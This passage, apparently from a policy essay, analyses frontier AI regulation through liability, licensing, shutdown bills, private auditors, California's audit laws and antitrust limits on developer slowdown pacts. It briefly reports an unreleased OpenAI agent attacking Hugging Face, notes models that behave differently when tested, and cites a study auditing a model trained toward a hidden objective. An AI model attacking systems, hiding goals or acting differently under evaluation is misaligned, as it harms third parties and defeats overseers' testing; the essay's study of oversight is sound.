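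Longer review for the first product of its kind is a drawback for medical devices, but it could also be a benefit in a race between AI developers. Choi and colleagues concluded that something other than liability has to reduce the advantage of being first. A longer review for the first model at each level of capability would do this, so developers would have less reason to cut safety work to reach that level early. The same delay would discourage a careful developer from pioneering a safer design, unless officials could recognise the design and review it faster.

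### Approval together with liability

A licence and liability can make up for each other's weaknesses. Suppose an accident would cost $5 trillion and officials can check only the first $500 million of safety spending, so the licence requires that amount. The table shows what developers with different assets would spend on safety.

| Developer's assets | Strict liability alone | Licence alone | Both |
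|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $300 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| $800 billion | $508 million | $500 million | $508 million |
| $2 trillion | $599 million | $500 million | $599 million |

The licence matters most for the developer with the fewest assets, cutting that developer's spending plus expected harm from $5.3 billion to about $1.2 billion. The richest developer spends more than the licence requires because it has more to lose, but it would spend only $500 million if approval protected it from lawsuits. Experience with medical devices is a reason not to give licensed developers that protection.

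Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles reach a similar conclusion in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a theoretical study of algorithms whose harmful side effects are uncertain. They find that neither official approval nor compulsory testing is enough to achieve the best result for society. If tests are cheap, compulsory testing combined with liability comes close, even when developers can't pay for all the harm. Testing reveals dangers before release, and liability gives developers a reason to act on them. The result is less reassuring for frontier AI if thorough tests are expensive or models behave differently when they detect a test.

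Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, in *Regulation with Experimentation* (2022), also consider the period after release, when people keep learning about a product and the authorities can withdraw it. They conclude that approval should be lenient when companies are also liable for harm. When a product brings large benefits to people other than its maker, they would remove liability, because liability could discourage the company from offering the product.

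Frontier AI may well bring such benefits, so their analysis gives some support to developers that want protection from lawsuits. But a regulator can safely approve a product leniently and withdraw it later only if evidence that it is harmful arrives in time. That is likely for a model that gives poor medical advice. If a model could help someone start an epidemic, the first such evidence might be the epidemic itself, so approval would have to be stricter.

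### Powers to block or stop a model

By early December 2026 Congress had not passed any of the main proposals for stopping a frontier model.

| Proposal | Who could act | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft bill | A federal judge in Washington, at the Commerce Department's request | A foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured |
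| Senate draft | The government, with a right of challenge in federal court | An unsafe model |
| FRONTIER Act | The Commerce Secretary | An imminent catastrophic risk |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The Department of Homeland Security | A serious incident |

Under Anthropic's draft, the danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. All other federal agencies would lose any power to suspend a model. Baker Botts describes the draft as early and private, so it may change.

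Stan cites a Reuters report that the Senate negotiators are Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. In September they had published no text and had not settled how much power the government would have. The FRONTIER Act, as written, would grant the widest power, because the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's development and internal use as well as its release, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Such an emergency order could have stopped OpenAI's test if officials had known about the danger in time.

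The main practical difference is whether a model can stay in use while the developer and the government are in dispute. Anthropic's draft would let it keep running until a judge ordered otherwise. Under the Senate draft, the government could apparently block a release first and leave the developer to go to court. Suppose a model is worth $30 million a day to its developer and customers, and has a 1 in 1,000 chance each day of causing the $50 billion accident. The expected harm from leaving it in use is $50 million a day, so the government should stop it before the case is heard. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, the expected harm is $5 million a day, and the model should stay in use until the judge decides. A fast emergency hearing would reduce the loss from wrongly stopping a model or wrongly leaving it in use.

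The power to order a model off the market can also encourage developers to spend on safety before anyone is hurt. Suppose a flaw has a 5% chance of leading to a 30-day ban on a model that makes its developer $30 million a day. The expected loss is $45 million, so the developer would spend up to that amount to fix the flaw first. Hausman thought the prospect of a shutdown made nuclear plant owners more careful in much the same way. The incentive depends on officials finding the flaw, so a developer might also gain by not recording it.

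The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep the technical ability to shut down their systems and to report serious incidents within 15 days. The department could then order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials. Penalties for defying an emergency order would reach $20 million a day, less than a quarter of Anthropic's average daily revenue in the first half of 2026. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack on Hugging Face. The bill would probably not have covered that attack, because it excludes incidents during structured testing and systems that a company doesn't offer to others.

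An ordoliberal would probably prefer these powers to a training licence, since developers could enter the market, set prices and choose their methods without permission. The published test and independent judge in Anthropic's draft leave less room for lobbying than an official's opinion that a model is "unsafe". The draft's weakness is that it requires a near-term danger, so the government might have to wait until it was too late to act. A neoclassical economist could accept more discretion for officials if judges were too slow or knew too little about the technology.

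Other proposals come closer to the ban on investment that Röpke rejected. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency existed to protect the public, and would ban the release of superintelligence. Crowell & Moring report that the bill's criteria for superintelligence include the ability to get into secured computer systems without authorisation, which OpenAI's agents have arguably shown already. Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill that would prohibit models capable of improving themselves until federal safeguards are in place. A neoclassical economist could support a pause only if the harm it prevented outweighed what developers and customers would lose by waiting.

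OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules in September, according to Reuters. The call fits Stigler's theory, but it also fits the theory of the race, because a developer that wants to be more careful gains from a rule that binds its rivals too. Senate negotiators were still arguing that month over who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar wants developers to work with government experts to test and verify their models. In early December, AP found no clear consensus in Congress on which ideas could become law.

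## Private auditors and certified overseers

A government can require safety tests but leave the testing to private auditors, as it does with company accounts, and concentrate on checking the auditors. This eases the government's shortage of expertise, because a private company can usually pay engineers more than an agency can. But an auditor that depends on a developer for its income has a reason to overlook faults.

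### Regulatory markets

Jack Clark, who worked on policy at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield made the best-known proposal of this kind in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). They want government to set the required results and leave the methods to private overseers. The government would license several overseers, and every AI company would have to buy oversight from one. Their later version, *Regulatory Markets* (2023), gives an example from banking, in which the government would set a minimum for consumers' access to credit. Each overseer would have to show that the banks it oversees met that minimum, or risk losing its licence.

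Developers could switch overseers, so overseers would compete on cost and efficiency. If one overseer met the government's target with manual tests that cost a developer $200 million a year, and a rival met it with automated tests that cost $120 million, developers would move to the rival, and the first would have to improve its methods or lose its customers. Officials would not need to understand either set of tests, which answers much of Hayek's worry about the limits of what officials can know.

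An overseer can also cut its customers' costs by asking less of them, as the New York garages did when they passed polluting cars. Clark and Hadfield rely on the licence to prevent this, since an overseer keeps it only by achieving the outcome the government sets. That should work where bad outcomes are common enough to count. For example, a government could compare the accident rates of self-driving cars under different overseers fairly quickly. Catastrophes are too rare for such a comparison. An overseer that approved 30 careless models, each with the 2% risk from the worked example, would still have a 55% chance of a clean record.

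The government would therefore have to judge overseers by something it can observe sooner, such as whether they find planted faults. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a concealed aim and asked four teams to discover it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which could question the model but not examine its weights or training data, failed. A regulator could run similar tests and withdraw licences from overseers that kept missing the planted faults, though real faults might be harder to find.

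Overseers of frontier AI would also have very few customers. If five developers share three overseers, losing one customer could cost an overseer half its income, so it would be reluctant to fail any of them. Clark and Hadfield's idea suits the thousands of companies that use AI better than the few that train frontier models.

### Which payments keep overseers vigilant

In *Both eyes open* (2023), Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han study how a government should pay overseers. They use evolutionary game theory, in which players gradually copy the strategies that have earned the highest payoffs. Overseers decide whether to invest in good tests, and developers learn to adjust their behaviour to how closely their overseer checks them.

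Bova and his co-authors find that paying overseers a bounty for each unsafe developer they catch can easily fail to reward vigilance. Suppose, with invented figures, that thorough testing costs an overseer $10 million a year and the bounty is $50 million. Developers behave safely only when their overseer is thorough, so a thorough overseer never catches anyone and loses $10 million a year. A lax overseer catches no one either, but it has no costs. Overseers therefore stop investing in tests, and developers stop being careful.

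*Both eyes open* recommends paying overseers unless the government finds that they missed unsafe behaviour they should have detected. An overseer would then lose money by missing a danger, as an insurer does. If the payment is $50 million and thorough oversight costs $10 million, a thorough overseer keeps $40 million. A lax overseer keeps less on average if the government has more than a 20% chance of discovering what it missed.

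So the government still needs some way to discover failures, and for the worst risks it can't wait for an accident. The example has another gap. If every developer behaved safely regardless of its overseer, a lax overseer would have no failures to miss and would earn $10 million more than a thorough one. This would do little harm until a developer noticed that its overseer was lax and became less careful.

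### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on who should choose and pay auditors comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required plants with high pollution potential to submit yearly environmental audits, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment that changed this arrangement for a randomly chosen half of 473 plants and followed both halves for two years.

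The researchers randomly assigned auditors to the plants in the new system and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers then repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), when 59% actually did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Under the new system, the share of readings that auditors falsely reported as compliant fell by about 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time were more honest under the new one, which suggests that the old system's terms, rather than a few dishonest auditors, caused the false reports.

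The plants also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much emissions vary between plants), and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. Those plants were most at risk from an honest report because the state could close them. Accurate audits would probably have changed much less if the regulator had been unable to punish anyone.

The experiment introduced all the changes together, so it can't show how much random assignment would achieve without the central fund or the repeated measurements. It also concerned pollutants that two engineers can measure with the same instrument. Two honest auditors could disagree about whether a model is likely to deceive its users, and a repeat test would not settle who was right. Checks on the security of model weights, or on whether a developer ran the tests it promised, are more like pollution measurements because a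 second auditor could more easily confirm the result.

### Certification in exchange for protection from lawsuits

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes voluntary private oversight, with a reward for developers that accept it. Government would authorise private bodies to set standards and certify developers that met them. A certified developer would be protected from tort suits over harm that customers caused by misusing its models, but it would lose that protection if it had been reckless.

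The main objection, which van der Merwe and colleagues raised to such exchanges, is that a protected developer has no legal reason to do more than the certificate requires. If the certificate requires $150 million of safety work in the worked example, a developer that would otherwise have paid for all the harm cuts its spending from $230 million to $150 million, and the risk more than doubles. But a developer that would have paid for only 20% of the harm raises its spending from $69 million to $150 million. The exchange makes the public safer if lawsuits would have made the developer pay for less than about 45% of the harm.

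Ball answers that courts are a poor place to set AI safety standards because they decide one case at a time, after the harm, and developers can't predict what a jury will consider reasonable. A private body can inspect a developer before any harm occurs and revise its standards as models change. He also limits the protection to misuse by others, so a developer could still be liable for a test that got out of control, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face.

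This is a fair defence of certification, but it doesn't show that certification has to come with legal protection. Courts already tend to excuse a company when a criminal misuses its product. If suits over misuse would mostly fail anyway, protection from them gives developers little reason to volunteer for audits. More developers would volunteer if the suits would often succeed, but the public would then give up more deterrence. A government could avoid this trade-off by making the audit compulsory and leaving liability as it is.

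### California's two laws

California considered giving AI developers legal protection in exchange for certification, then dropped the idea. Fathom, a nonprofit where Ball was a fellow, was the source of the bill, SB 813, according to the California Legislature's analysis. The March 2025 version would have given developers civil immunity for harm from certified models, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee (2025). A later draft would have required courts to presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the injured person showed otherwise, according to the drafting history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026).

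Neither provision was in SB 813 when Governor Gavin Newsom signed it into law on 9 September 2026. The law directs a state agency to designate "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in AI risks, but doesn't require anyone to have an audit. A developer may pay one of these auditors at market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. In a lawsuit over harm from AI, an audit that follows a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action" (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026).

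The liability clause could help or hurt an audited developer in court. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor, though it calls the exact meaning unclear. But if an audit found a fault and the developer ignored it, an injured person might use the audit against the developer. That risk gives developers a reason to fix the faults their auditors find, but also to avoid auditors who are likely to find many.

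The Business Software Alliance (2026), whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, opposed the bill partly because it thought the clause would push companies into audits that were supposed to be voluntary. It wanted the law to say that the lack of an audit could not by itself establish negligence. Some pressure to get an audit is good for safety, however. The alliance's stronger objection was that the bill set no minimum experience for auditors and no test of whether their methods worked.

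The companion law, AB 1405, regulates auditors who check whether an AI company's internal controls comply with state law. From January 2029 they must register with the state. They may not take on an audit if a financial or business interest would likely impair their objectivity, and they may not review their own earlier work. An auditor who breaks the rules can be removed from the registry and referred to the attorney general. An earlier draft barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The final version bars them from seeking or accepting such a job only during the audit, so an auditor can still hope to join the developer afterwards.

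Newsom's executive order of 18 September brought much of this forward. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026) reports that the agency must publish its criteria for verification organisations by May 2027 and finish the main work on the registry by December 2027.

### Compulsory audits

Illinois went further with SB 315, which requires annual audits from 2028, so a developer can't avoid an unfavorable finding by not hiring an auditor. California has come close to a similar rule. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that Newsom vetoed a 2024 bill that included outside safety audits. SB 53, the disclosure law he signed the following year, originally required independent audits from 2030, but a California Assembly analysis says legislators removed that requirement to meet opponents'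 concerns.

In November 2026 a panel of four experts, including Hadfield, recommended that California make audits compulsory. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the state would set baseline standards and auditors would test models during training, development and deployment. The audits would therefore include the internal testing that approval at release does not cover. The panel also wants the state to license auditors and consider assigning them to developers, as the researchers did in Gujarat.

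At an October hearing, a staff member at METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, said auditors were "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with developers, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | What follows from a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and Hadfield's proposal | The developer, from a licensed list | The developer | The overseer can impose penalties |
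| Gujarat experiment | Researchers, at random | A central fund | The state can punish the plant |
| California's SB 813 | The developer, if it wants an audit | The developer, at a price that can't depend on the result | No automatic penalty, but a court may consider the audit |
| California panel's proposal | Possibly the state | The developer | The state could order a shutdown in an emergency |

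Under AB 1405, the auditor gives the company a report that must list remedies for any deficiencies. If the report shows that a large developer broke its own safety framework, the state could seek a penalty under SB 53, but only up to $1 million per violation.

Suppose the law requires $150 million of safety work, and a developer that bears 10% of the harm does none of it. The developer saves about $72 million, after subtracting the extra harm it expects to bear. If the auditor catches it 90% of the time, a penalty of just over $80 million removes the gain. If a lenient auditor catches it only 20% of the time, the penalty has to exceed $360 million. A state that won't impose large penalties therefore needs much better auditors, but if the penalty were only $1 million, even perfect auditors would not change the developer's decision.

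The panel also proposed a surcharge on the fees developers pay auditors, to fund a public computing service called CalCompute. While audits are voluntary, the surcharge would make them more expensive and discourage some developers from buying them. If audits become compulsory, developers could no longer avoid the surcharge by skipping the audit, but they would still have a reason to choose the cheapest auditor.

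### Evaluators inside the company

An auditor who visits once a year sees mostly what the developer has prepared. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators on site could follow a training run as it happened and ask why staff had not acted on a warning, such as the one at OpenAI before the attack on Hugging Face. In his executive order, Newsom asked experts to consider making on-site verifiers compulsory, according to TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI*.

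American nuclear plants have had resident inspectors since the late 1970s. They work at the plant every day, but the federal regulator employs them and normally reassigns them within seven years so that they don't become too close to the staff. The plant's owner pays for them through fees to the regulator and has no say in choosing them.

The developers' promises are weaker because each developer can choose its evaluator. Anthropic's large contract with Accenture gives Accenture a strong reason to keep Anthropic happy. The two companies also have a commercial partnership, announced in December 2025, to help businesses adopt Anthropic's models. Accenture may well do the work honestly, but this is the kind of business relationship that AB 1405 requires auditors to examine before they accept a job. Evaluators hired under a voluntary promise also have no legal power to stop a training run, so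 a developer could continue despite their warning.

Even a nonprofit can depend on the company it examines. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI, according to the California Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*, and it relied on a model from the same family as those in the attack. METR probably could not have studied OpenAI's agents without OpenAI's cooperation, but a public fund could have paid for the computing power. CalCompute might do that for later investigations if California finances it, and auditors could then check a developer's results without asking the developer for computing power.

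## Agreements between developers to slow down

Outside evaluators can check that a developer keeps its promises, but they can't stop a rival from overtaking it in the meantime. If all the developers slowed down together, none would lose its place, and Gan calculated that a common pace could cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 6%. However, an agreement among competitors to hold back their products has the form of a cartel, whatever its purpose, and American antitrust law treats cartels severely. Ordoliberals distrust cartels even more. One of them, Franz Böhm, spent much of his career attacking an 1897 decision in which Germany's highest court enforced a cartel's contract against one of its members.

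### When rivals hold back without a contract

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when two profit-seeking companies would voluntarily slow down. Each company chooses how fast to develop its models, from a full stop to a maximum speed, and can change its speed at any time. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and society's preparations, rises at a fixed rate below the maximum speed. Whenever the more advanced company is above the threshold, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Each company earns more as its own models improve and less as its rival's do, but both earn more if their models improve equally.

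The companies might race, always going at full speed, or they might pace themselves. Under pacing, companies that are level with each other advance only as fast as the threshold rises once they reach it, and a company that falls behind goes at full speed until it catches up. If one company breaks away, the other therefore follows immediately, and the first gets more danger but no lasting lead. This prospect deters companies from breaking the agreement, as the threat of court action does for an ordinary contract.

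Pacing becomes stable once the danger is high enough for both companies to prefer it to a race. If the risk is the same at any height above the threshold, that happens when

*λ* ≥ (1 − *g*) × *k*,

where *λ* is the yearly risk of disaster, *g* is the speed of safety progress as a share of the maximum speed, and *k* is the yearly growth in each company's profits when both race. Suppose, with invented figures, that racing raises profits by 20% a year and safety advances at half the maximum speed. Pacing gives up half of the growth, so the companies prefer it only if racing carries a risk of at least 10% a year. Just below that figure they would race, with almost a 40% chance of disaster within five years. If safety advanced at 80% of the maximum speed, pacing would cost less growth and the cutoff would fall to 4%.

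Below the cutoff, only racing is stable. In a middle range above it, both racing and pacing are stable, and the outcome depends on what each company expects the other to do. A company that expects its rival to race gains nothing by waiting, because the danger depends on the more advanced model. At still higher risk, only pacing is stable. A company that is ahead can reduce the danger by waiting, even while its rival catches up, and the danger is great enough to make waiting worthwhile.

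An agreement would help most when the risk is in the middle range, where it only has to convince each company that the other will slow down. At high risk the companies would slow down anyway, and at low risk they wouldn't want to sign. The willingness of Hassabis and Amodei to pause if everyone else did is consistent with a middle level of risk, but nobody has measured the risk.

The public might want a slowdown long before the companies do. Fudenberg and Koh count only the companies' lost profits, but they note that a slowdown would be easier to sustain if companies also took losses to society into account. A tax on risk could make them do so even for a disaster that would ruin the company, whereas liability couldn't. Faster safety research also makes restraint more likely, though racing can remain stable even when safety advances almost as fast as capabilities.

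### Hidden models and distrust

A developer can secretly break an agreement to slow down because it uses new models internally before releasing them. If it goes at full speed while its rival keeps to half speed, and the rival takes six months to find out, it gains a lead worth three months of full-speed progress. If the rival finds out after one month, the lead is only about two weeks. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is therefore harder to sustain when detection takes longer. They also assume that a hidden model poses no danger until its release, but an unreleased model attacked Hugging Face.

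Evaluators inside each company could shorten the delay. Amodei calls placing them there the key step in verifying any commitment on pace. The critic thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomes the promise but reports that developers haven't given evaluators the full access an employee has, partly to protect trade secrets. Evaluators who can't see everything will reassure rivals less.

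*Racing to Ruin*, the earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh, deals with distrust. In its model, a company that stops can't start again, and each company suspects that the other may be a fanatic that will never stop. If trust is low, both race until disaster strikes, which is certain to happen eventually. If trust is intermediate, they may stop immediately or race to disaster. If trust is high, two rational companies are very unlikely to race forever.

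When companies trust each other moderately, more transparency can discourage them from stopping. If a company will soon learn whether its rival has stopped, it loses little by waiting for confirmation, so each waits for the other to go first. Stopping becomes stable again only when companies learn of each other's decisions even faster, because a company that stops can then count on a quick response. This result assumes that stopping is permanent. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 lasted weeks, and a company that can resume work risks much less by going first.

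Amodei said in January that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement" to slow down, but by September he was asking the government to help arrange one.

### Amodei's request and the response

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He proposed that developers give outside evaluators access, that developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments then seek wider agreement, including with China. He did not want to halt training. He thought an extra year or two before models became critically capable could greatly reduce the danger, if developers spent the time making models safer.

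Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* lists possible limits on the computing power used for training, on training runs, and on the use of AI to improve AI. Developers could also agree on checkpoints. For example, a model able to break into computers by itself would have to pass certain safety tests before work on it continued.

Reports differ on how much legal protection the developers wanted. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* quotes Amodei's request for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, describes a waiver for talks about joint limits on pace. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that by October AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow down together.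 A waiver that lets developers share a method for detecting deceptive models need not let them agree on a release date.

OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said that OpenAI had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks, and that the three companies didn't need a waiver to discuss it. This doesn't really contradict Amodei if Lehane meant technical talks. But Sam Altman also said that OpenAI would not wait for a waiver, as Stan reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026).

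The lawsuit in that title came within about a week of Amodei's essay. Four consumers accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of already agreeing to slow down, and cited the companies' public statements as evidence. American law lets competitors watch one another and react independently, which is all that pacing requires in Fudenberg and Koh's model. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court required plaintiffs to allege facts that suggest an actual agreement, not just similar behaviour. Several chief executives endorsed one plan within hours, which is more than similar behaviour but well short of a deal about what each will do.

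Officials were unsympathetic. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both new regulations and an antitrust exemption. He was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. Treasury Secretary Bessent similarly warned Congress about regulatory capture. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports a milder response from Stanley Woodward, the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, who thought existing law left room for cooperation on safety and offered to meet any developer with a concern.

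### The White House Accord

On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of it. Each promises to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and to ensure they don't hack other systems. Each company also promises an internal team to check these controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of its board to receive their reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

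Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the agreement names no common auditor or testing method. Each company also remains free to choose how fast it develops AI, how much computing power it uses and when it releases a model.

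The accord also commits the companies to meet and set common standards, and suggests that its steps might later become law. A newcomer might then have to follow rules that its largest competitors wrote.

### Arguments for and against a waiver

The argument for an antitrust waiver is that the law could treat a joint slowdown harshly. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits of most agreements against the harm to competition, but they condemn a bare agreement to limit output without considering its benefits. The law firm Holland & Knight doubts that any safety argument would save a slowdown that a court put in that category. The law on joint research gives only partial protection. Customers who win an antitrust case can collect three times their losses.

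*National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) shows why an agreement to slow down could be hard to defend under antitrust law. The society forbade its members to bid against one another on price, and argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court refused to consider this argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Developers that defended an agreement to slow down by saying competition made AI dangerous would be making much the same argument.

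Official guidance does little to clarify whether developers may agree to slow down. In 2014 the FTC and the Justice Department said that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to break the law, but Mondaq notes that their statement doesn't settle whether competitors may coordinate on pace or release dates. The agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024. aicentral reported in *The “Safety” Cartel* that they had sought views on a replacement but had not issued one. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a developer to avoid even harmless talks.

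Jonathan Kanter, who ran the antitrust division under President Biden, replies that companies don't need to coordinate to make safe products and that the law doesn't forbid genuine work on safety. He is probably right about technical cooperation. But a developer in a race may fall too far behind if it takes the time to make its product safe and its rivals don't slow down too, so his first point assumes that the problem Amodei wants to solve doesn't exist.

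Other critics doubt the developers' motives. David Sacks, in a post quoted in Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), told them to stop pretending they needed to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) compares Amodei's plan to economist Bruce Yandle's alliance of "bootleggers and Baptists", in which illegal liquor sellers and preachers both supported a ban on Sunday sales. It argues that Anthropic accepts evaluators because it hopes the state will impose the same burden on its rivals. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, adds that Anthropic is currently ahead in the race it wants to slow.

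Anthropic may well benefit from an agreement to slow down, but the leading company also gives up the most if others can catch up while it waits. The American Conservative, which criticizes the plan, acknowledges that Amodei's essay described regulation covering every American frontier developer as the most effective method. A company that mainly wanted a private cartel would have little reason to ask for such regulation.

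One worry is that AI developers could use safety talks to agree that none of them will spend more on protecting third parties. European carmakers made a similar agreement about diesel exhaust. Between 2009 and 2014, Daimler, BMW and Volkswagen held regular technical meetings about cleaning the exhaust and agreed not to clean it more thoroughly than the law required. The European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million in 2021, but did not fine Daimler because it had revealed the cartel.

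On balance, the agencies should publish clear guidance that lets developers share safety methods, incidents and warnings. Agreements to limit the pace of development need more than the agencies' permission, because the developers would be deciding how much risk other people face and how long customers wait for better models.

### Three ways to set a common pace

Developers could agree on a pace by themselves, or Congress could exempt such an agreement from antitrust law and have officials supervise it. The government did something similar during the Covid-19 pandemic, when it used the Defense Production Act to let medical suppliers coordinate under official oversight. Congress could also set the pace by law, and developers would then need neither an agreement with each other nor an exemption.

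| Form | Whom it binds | What deters a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Private agreement | Developers that choose to join | The others speed up again |
| Supervised exemption | Developers that choose to join | The others speed up again, and officials can end the exemption |
| Public rule | Every developer in the country | Fines or an order to stop |

In November, Amodei moved towards a public rule, outlining a law that would require risk assessments, audits and evaluators inside each company, control the pace of frontier development, and set speed limits to keep AI from taking over its own development completely. thezvi quotes him as saying that the law should not weaken liability and that states should be free to go further in most areas. He means liability for negligence, not strict liability.

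The effect on newcomers depends partly on what the limit measures. If it caps capability, a small company can keep growing until it reaches the cap. If it restricts how much each company may improve in a year, the leaders stay in front, much as quotas preserve market shares in a cartel. A private agreement doesn't bind newcomers, but its members could still hurt them. Google, for example, sells computing power to other AI companies and could refuse to supply any that didn't join. Officials supervising an exemption could forbid this, though they would depend on the members for much of their information. A public rule is the hardest for a newcomer to avoid, unless it applies only to models near the frontier.

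None of the three would stop a foreign developer from training and using a powerful model at home. If American developers are six months ahead and slow to half speed, a foreign rival at full speed catches up in a year. If restrictions on chip exports hold the rival to three quarters of full speed, it needs two years. Amodei supports such restrictions, but they also make Chinese cooperation harder to secure. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes China's state-run Global Times, which called Amodei's plan an attempt to curb Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. Trump also rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins".

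Unlike a private agreement between developers, a public rule could cover foreign models sold in the United States. Even if the United States waived its antitrust law for such an agreement, developers could still be liable abroad. The European Union's main treaty expressly forbids agreements that limit technical development, although it allows exceptions when consumers get a fair share of the benefits.

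If developers agreed on a common pace, safety work would cost each of them less, because they would no longer lose customers to a faster rival while testing a model. In the earlier example of a race, a developer that bears all the harm would go back to spending the efficient amount on safety. One that bears only 10% would still spend nothing, because having more time for safety work doesn't by itself give it a reason to do it.

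Checkpoints would give developers some reason to invest in safety during a slowdown. A developer held at a checkpoint can't move on until its own model passes safety tests, whereas a pause with a fixed end date ends whether or not anyone has used the time well. Developers would then compete to pass first. This could bring a lot of money into safety, especially under a public rule that no developer could opt out of. The developers should not write the tests, since all of them would gain from easy ones. Even with good tests, some of the money would go into passing them rather than into making models safer.
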